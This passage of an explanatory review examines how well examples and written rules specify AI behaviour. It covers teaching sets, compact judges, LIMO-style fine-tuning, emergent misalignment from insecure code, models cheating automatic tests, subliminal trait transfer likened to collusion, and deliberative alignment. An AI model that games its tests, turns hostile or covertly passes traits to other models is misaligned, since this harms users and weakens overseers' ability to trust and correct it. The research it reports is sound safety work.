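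The theory describes Bayesian learners with many examples, whereas real networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts parameters step by step. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which small transformers also moved first towards a simpler solution and later towards a more complex one. There, though, the simpler solution worked on new cases, while the more complex one had memorised the training data. A preference for simplicity can therefore help or harm, depending on whether the intended rule is the simple one.

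Compression bounds and underspecification are compatible because the bounds limit average error on familiar kinds of cases, while the argument from underspecification concerns cases that are rare or missing in the data. Some researchers object that developers have made models much more useful and better behaved without understanding their internal structure. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply that engineers also built steam engines before they understood thermodynamics, but needed the theory to run them safely at extreme pressures. The comparison supports caution in unfamiliar conditions, but it doesn't show how often training produces a wrong rule that passes the usual tests.

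### Missing targets and disputed labels

A large network can represent so many rules that the developer's target, or something very close to it, is probably among them. But the useful guarantees come from making this class of rules smaller, which can exclude the target, so a developer who wants a better guarantee may have to accept a worse judge. On the largest dataset in the study by Lamb and colleagues, the most compact adapters had error rates 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than LoRA adapters. Most of this difference was present before the researchers rounded the numbers, so it came mainly from the restricted form of the adapter.

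The certificates also assume that each pair of prompt and response has one correct label, but people often disagree about whether a response is harmful. The developer can settle this by defining the target as the majority verdict of a fixed panel. Every label is then correct by definition, but the certificate covers only how well the judge predicts the panel, which may be wrong. If different people label different examples, the labels are inconsistent, which a large random sample can tolerate but a teaching set can't.

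Labels are most reliable when a program can check the answer. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua contrast proof checkers with software tests. A sound proof checker accepts only valid proofs of the stated theorem, which is exactly what a mathematician wants, whereas a program can pass every test and still contain a bug that appears only on other inputs. The label "passes the tests" can therefore be undisputed without establishing that the program is correct.

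### Written answers and long tasks

Most language models write text instead of answering yes or no. An example of a good reply shows that this reply is acceptable, but not which other replies are. One solution is to treat the prompt and the reply together as the situation, as the safety judges do. The examples then specify a rule for judging replies, but the model that writes the replies may still break it.

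Another solution is to score the whole answer as right or wrong. But a language model picks its tokens partly at random, so it may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) solves this problem by treating the random numbers used to pick tokens as part of the situation. Once we fix these numbers in advance, the prompt and the parameters determine the whole answer, and each situation again has a single label.

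Zhu and colleagues first trained a model with 4 billion parameters by rewarding correct answers. They then transferred its skills to a copy with a very small adapter, which kept 84% to 97% of the accuracy. The copy's guaranteed accuracy was 6% to 11% below its measured accuracy on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database questions. The guaranteed accuracy was 9% to 51% above the original model's accuracy, so the copy had learned something that applied to new questions. The smallest of the four training sets had almost 440,000 questions, far more than most developers could label by hand.

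The same method covers some tasks where later situations depend on earlier actions. For the database questions, the model could send up to five queries and read the results before it answered. If the database always gives the same response to the same query, the prompt, the parameters and the random numbers determine the entire exchange, so the exchange counts as one situation with one label. The method also covers environments with chance events if the random numbers that determine those events don't depend on the model. The drawback is that a task with a thousand steps still provides only one example.

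The method doesn't cover live online tools or environments that change between training and use. For example, people who receive an email assistant's messages react to them and may learn to exploit its predictable behaviour. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add that a model that learns by acting influences its own training data. Zhu and colleagues show that labelled examples from a new source can provide a new guarantee, with no penalty for description length, if the developer chose the model independently of those examples. This works once the new source is stable, but the guarantee doesn't cover future changes.

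### A small rule outside the model

A developer can also put the permission rule in a separate program instead of the language model. For the email rule, the model writes the message, and the program sends it only if the recipient is in the address book, no file is attached and the user has clicked "approve". The model has no other way to send email.

The bounds hold for this program if the developer restricts it to checklists on ten recorded features. The rule class is then known and contains the target, every decision is yes or no, and the program looks at each message separately. If the user gives correct labels and the program considers every checklist that fits them, the five messages from the earlier table specify the rule exactly. A developer who can write the checklist doesn't need to teach it, but can still use the five messages as a test, because if the program contains a checklist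 and handles all five correctly, that checklist is the right one.

El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, argue more generally for systems that perform a few well-specified tasks. They call a system specialised if outsiders can ask it to do only a few things, however complex it is inside. The permission program meets this definition because it answers only one question. But they acknowledge that people can't always state the rules they follow, which limits what a developer can put into such a program.

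The email rule suits this approach because ordinary software records all three of its conditions. A fourth condition, "contains confidential information", would have to be inferred from the text. The developer could use a language model, or train a small classifier on embeddings, which are the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) reports reasonably tight bounds for classifiers of this kind, but such a bound still allows mistakes. If the classifier misses confidential information in 5% of messages that meet the other three conditions, the program will send those messages even though its logic is correct.

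A mistake in a feature can also spoil the teaching set. Suppose the developer shows a confidential message that meets the other three conditions and correctly labels it "no". If the classifier marks the message as not confidential, the target checklist would permit it. This contradicts the label, so the example eliminates the target.

The program also can't prevent harm that its features don't describe. An approved message to a colleague with no attachment may still contain a false accusation, and the user may have approved it without reading it. If the assistant can also share folders or send calendar invitations, it can pass on a file without sending an email, so the developer needs a rule for each of these actions.

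A program that checks each message separately also cannot apply rules about several messages together. Two messages may each be harmless but together reveal who is about to lose their job. To prevent this, the program would have to keep a record of earlier messages and apply a rule to the whole sequence. The developer would then need one of the languages for rules about time, in which teaching sets can be very large or infinite.

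## What small sets of examples do to language models

A developer who leaves the permission rule inside the language model can still try to teach it the rule by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new examples. A thousand examples can change a model's behaviour a great deal, and researchers usually measure the change with a test score. But a better score doesn't show that the examples specified a rule, because models that learned different rules can get the same score.

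In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a Meta model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts with good replies. Until then, the model had only been through pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. On 300 new prompts, human judges rated its replies at least as good as those of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in 43% of cases. It also tended to do better than a version trained on 52,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model acquires almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that the examples mainly teach it which style and format to use.

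Thirteen of the 1,000 training examples showed the model refusing all or part of a harmful request. After training, it responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, including only six of the ten with malicious intent. It was more likely to fail when that intent was implied rather than stated. The model had learned to refuse some requests, but the 13 examples did not specify which requests it should refuse.

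### A thousand solved problems

Two studies from early 2025 found similar effects in mathematics. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 hard questions with worked solutions written by a Google model. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American contest for strong high-school students, its score rose from eight correct answers (26.7%) to 15 (50.0%). It reached 56.7% when the researchers also made it reason for longer by adding "Wait" each time it would have stopped. Training on 1,000 random examples from the same pool of 59,000 worked much worse, and training on the whole pool added little.

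Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, chose 817 problems from tens of millions and compared them with much larger training sets.

| Starting model | Training examples | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none | 16.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 100,000 from NuminaMath | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 114,000 from OpenThoughts | 50.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 817 from LIMO | 57.1% |
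| Qwen1.5-32B-Chat | 817 from LIMO | 10.0% |

Ye and colleagues averaged 16 attempts at each problem, while Muennighoff and colleagues used one. This may explain why the two studies report different starting scores for the same model.

The last row of the table shows how much the result depends on pretraining. Qwen1.5 has the same architecture and number of parameters as Qwen2.5, but its pretraining included less high-quality material on mathematics and code. After training on the same 817 examples, it scored 47 percentage points lower. Ye and colleagues conclude that the examples draw out abilities the model already has. Qwen2.5 may also have seen the test problems during pretraining, since Alibaba released it months after the contest.

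Later work supports the view that results depend on the starting model. *LIMO* and *s1* used worked solutions, whereas *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) trained smaller models by rewarding them on sets of 8 to 2,048 problems. In mathematics, Qwen models did about as well with small sets as with large ones, while the performance of Meta's Llama models depended heavily on having more problems. According to the review *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the smallest sets of worked solutions work best on larger models.

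Small sets don't always work better than larger ones, and researchers are still studying why. *Input-Time Scaling* (2025) found that the advantage of the LIMO examples over lower-quality data shrank as models became more capable. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) works out mathematically when a small selected set beats the full data, depending on the amount and quality of the data.

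The approach also works for longer tasks. *LIMI* (2025) reports that training a model on 78 examples of multi-step agent tasks led to a score of 73.5% on the AgencyBench test, compared with 47.8% after training on a different set of 10,000 examples. The paper calls this an improvement of 53.7 percentage points, but the difference is 25.7 points, and 53.7% is roughly the relative gain.

### Why these are not teaching sets

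A teaching set must exclude every rival rule, but nobody who built these training sets listed the rivals or checked that the examples excluded them. The researchers chose problems for difficulty, variety and solution quality, then tested the trained models on other problems.

The labels also worked differently from those in a teaching set. When Muennighoff and colleagues had a model grade the solutions in their set, it judged only 53.6% correct. They kept the wrong ones to teach the process of reasoning. A consistent learner would have ruled out the target rule at the first wrong answer, but the fine-tuned model improved greatly. It seems to have learned to work at length and check its steps, which a solution can demonstrate even if its final answer is wrong.

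A small set of examples can teach a model to solve problems without determining how it will respond to a misleading step. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) tested whether models can recover after someone inserts misleading steps into their reasoning. The LIMO model scored decently on ordinary problems but was the worst at recovering. The researchers then trained some 3-billion-parameter models on 600 or 800 selected examples and others on more than 8,000. The models trained on fewer examples weren't always worse, but their ability to recover varied greatly between versions saved at different points in training, even when their ordinary scores were similar.

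### One example, several rules

In *Think Big, Teach Small* (2021), Jaimovitch-López, Castellano-Falcón and colleagues gave language models the minimal sets of examples that teaching theory recommends. They took rules from a programming language with seven instructions and chose the examples for a learner that always picks the shortest program that fits them. For the rule "print the first character", they used a single example, in which the input 0 gives the output 0.

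That example also fits "copy the input" and "always print 0". It specifies the intended rule only because printing one character is the shortest of these programs in that language. There is no reason to expect a person or a language model to rank the programs the same way, and either might well treat copying as simpler.

On 300 such rules, GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, answered 18.4% of test questions correctly after seeing the minimal set. Two more examples raised its score to 30.9%, and another three raised it to 43.4%. Its score rose from 37% to 75% on the simplest rules, but only from 10% to 22% on the most complex. Jaimovitch-López and colleagues conclude that the minimal set is rarely sufficient. In a smaller comparison on eight rules, GPT-3 did better on average than 30 human volunteers, so people didn't share the teacher's preferences either. Today's models are far more capable,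 but when an example fits several rules, capability alone can't determine which one the teacher meant.

Language models seem to prefer simple rules in some sense. In *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024) gave models prompts containing labelled examples of invented concepts, such as "bnik". The models did better on concepts with shorter logical formulas.

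A model may also get the rule wrong because it misjudges which rules fit the examples. *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* tested this with five possible rules: multiples of 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17. If 34 is labelled yes, only "multiples of 17" fits. The learner was GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, with its reasoning set to the minimum. The researchers chose this weak setting because stronger models made almost no mistakes with these rules.

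The researchers first asked the model 20 times about every pair of a rule and a number up to 1,000, to find its mistakes. They then gave it single numbers that each fit exactly one of the rules, so that each was in theory a perfect teaching set, and asked which rule it was. With numbers it could check reliably, the model chose the wrong rule less than 10% of the time, and often never. With other numbers, it was often wrong more than half the time and sometimes every time. In a harder version, they gave the model one number labelled yes and one labelled no, such as 35 and 14, which together fit only the rule "multiples of 5". It made more mistakes in this version, and they depended less on how well it could check the individual numbers.

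The paper therefore recommends that a learner count how many examples each rule seems to fit, instead of discarding a rule at the first mismatch. Its Theorem 1 wrongly states that adding correct examples can't lower this learner's chance of success if its error rate on each example is below one half and the same for every rule. Suppose the only possible rules are the target and one rival, which disagree on two messages. The learner misjudges whether a rule fits the first message 1% of the time, and the second 40% of the time. The target gets the higher count 98% of the time with the first message alone, but 83% of the time with both, because the learner gives both judgements equal weight. A developer can therefore make a model less likely to learn the intended rule by adding a correct example that the model finds hard to judge.

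### Insecure code and unrelated answers

Examples can also teach far more than the developer intended. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code. In each example, the assistant supplied code with a security flaw and didn't mention it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

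After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to eight selected questions about 20% of the time. For example, it praised the idea of AI enslaving people or gave dangerous advice. On a broader set of questions the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions, and neither did a version trained on secure code.

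The most informative control kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user said they needed it for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. The model trained on this version showed no misalignment on the eight questions. The change in stated purpose had changed what the model learned from the same code.

In the terms of teaching theory, the original examples fit at least two rules, "put security flaws into code" and "act against the user's interests". Both rules produce the same answers to the coding requests but different answers elsewhere. The training set contained only coding requests, so it did not exclude the broader rule. To exclude it with examples, the developer would have to add ordinary questions with helpful answers, and the model would still have to learn that code is an exception.

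In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) investigated why models learn the broader rule. They trained models on bad medical advice and found that they could confine the bad behaviour to medicine only by penalising changes to the models' answers on other topics. The general solution, being harmful across topics, was simpler than the narrow one in that it fitted the training examples with a smaller change to the parameters. It was also more robust to random disturbances.

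In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause of the misalignment inside the model. They identified a pattern of internal activity, which they call a "toxic persona", that also occurs when the model reads quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern made a normal model misaligned, and further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed the misalignment. This fits the other evidence that the model had already learned many kinds of character in pretraining and that a narrow set of examples was enough to select one. But good answers on the test questions after retraining don't show that the model would behave well everywhere.

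The stated purpose also mattered in a more realistic setting. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained a model on programming tasks where it could cheat the automatic tests. As it learned to cheat, it became misaligned in other ways. When the training prompts said cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misalignment mostly disappeared.

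### Lists of numbers that carry a preference

A person reading the examples in these experiments could see the insecure code or the cheating. But Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that examples can pass on a trait unrelated to their visible content. They instructed a model to love owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and filtered out everything except numbers and simple punctuation. After they fine-tuned a copy of the original model on 10,000 of these lists, it answered "owl" more than 60% of the time when asked for its favourite animal, up from 12%. Lists from a model without the instruction had no such effect.

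The researchers repeated the experiment with a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. They also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The copy trained on the remaining lists still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of the test questions.

The effect mostly disappeared when the two models came from different base models. It also disappeared when the researchers put the lists into the prompt instead of training on them. Cloud and colleagues give a mathematical reason. Suppose two networks start with identical parameters and one of them takes a small training step towards some trait. If the other then takes a small step towards imitating the first one's outputs, on any inputs, its parameters move no further from the first network's, and usually closer. The argument requires the shared starting point. It covers only small steps, so it doesn't by itself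 explain the size of the effect in large models.

This resembles collusion, because the trait passes through the choice of examples and not through the hypotheses their content eliminates. Nobody agreed on a code, but the shared parameters take the place of an agreement, and the developer may not know there is anything to decode. Reading or filtering the examples therefore can't rule out the effect. A developer can check whether it depends on a particular learner by training a model from a different family on the same data. If only the related model acquires the trait, the trait probably came from the shared starting point.

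### Writing the rule down

A developer who can state the rule can give the model that statement instead of examples. One sentence can state all three conditions of the email rule, and a sentence such as "every warning must have a later confirmation" covers infinitely many timelines. But the model still has to interpret the sentence as intended and follow it, and the developer can forget to state a condition.

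In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models meet requirements that the prompt leaves out. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They wrote prompts that stated some requirements and omitted others, and checked the answers of three models from 2024 and early 2025. For 41.1% of the unstated requirements they tested across models and prompts, the model complied more than 98% of the time. On average, though, accuracy was 22.6% lower when a requirement was unstated.

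When requirements were left unstated, the models met 70.7% of common ones about format but only 22.9% of conditional ones, such as warning a traveller about the weather when it matters. A developer who relies on the model's defaults is therefore most likely to miss the exceptions, as is one who relies on a small set of examples.

A model's defaults can also change between versions. When Yang and colleagues moved the same prompts to another version of a model, accuracy fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of the unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. After one update, GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce easily skimmed text, a quality the prompt had not asked for. A behaviour that looks like part of the rule may therefore be a default of one version of the model.

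Stating every requirement didn't solve the problem. As prompts grew from one requirement to 19, accuracy on the stated requirements fell by up to 19%, with larger drops in the smaller model. Newer models may follow long lists better. The researchers had more success with a method that tested each requirement to decide which ones to state. Their methods improved accuracy by 4.8% on average, and this one also produced shorter prompts. The study shows that a model can fail to meet a requirement even when the prompt states it clearly. It didn't compare written requirements with labelled examples, so it can't show which a developer should prefer.

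### Training on principles and reasons

Developers can also use written rules in training. In *Deliberative Alignment*, Guan and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI argue that ordinary safety training uses data inefficiently and leaves boundaries unclear because the model has to infer the standards from large numbers of labelled examples. They instead had a model generate answers while reasoning about the text of the safety rules. They then removed that text from the prompts and trained on the reasoning and answers, which taught the model to recall the rules itself.

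OpenAI's o1, trained this way, resisted attempts to get around its safety rules better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. But o1 differs from GPT-4o in other ways, including its training in long reasoning, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the written rules. The method still uses examples. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that it shapes a model only indirectly, by changing its training data, as do training from human preferences and training from a written list of principles. A written principle can therefore still lead to an unintended rule, although it may make the intended one much easier to find.

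Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, explains the reasons behind most of its guidance for a similar purpose. It gives the example of a model trained always to recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic, even when this doesn't serve the person. Such a model might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping. Every training example would fit both the narrow instruction and the worse motive. Anthropic offers this as a reason for its approach, not as an experimental result. The control with the computer security class gives it some support, since changing the stated reason was enough to change what the model learned from the same code.
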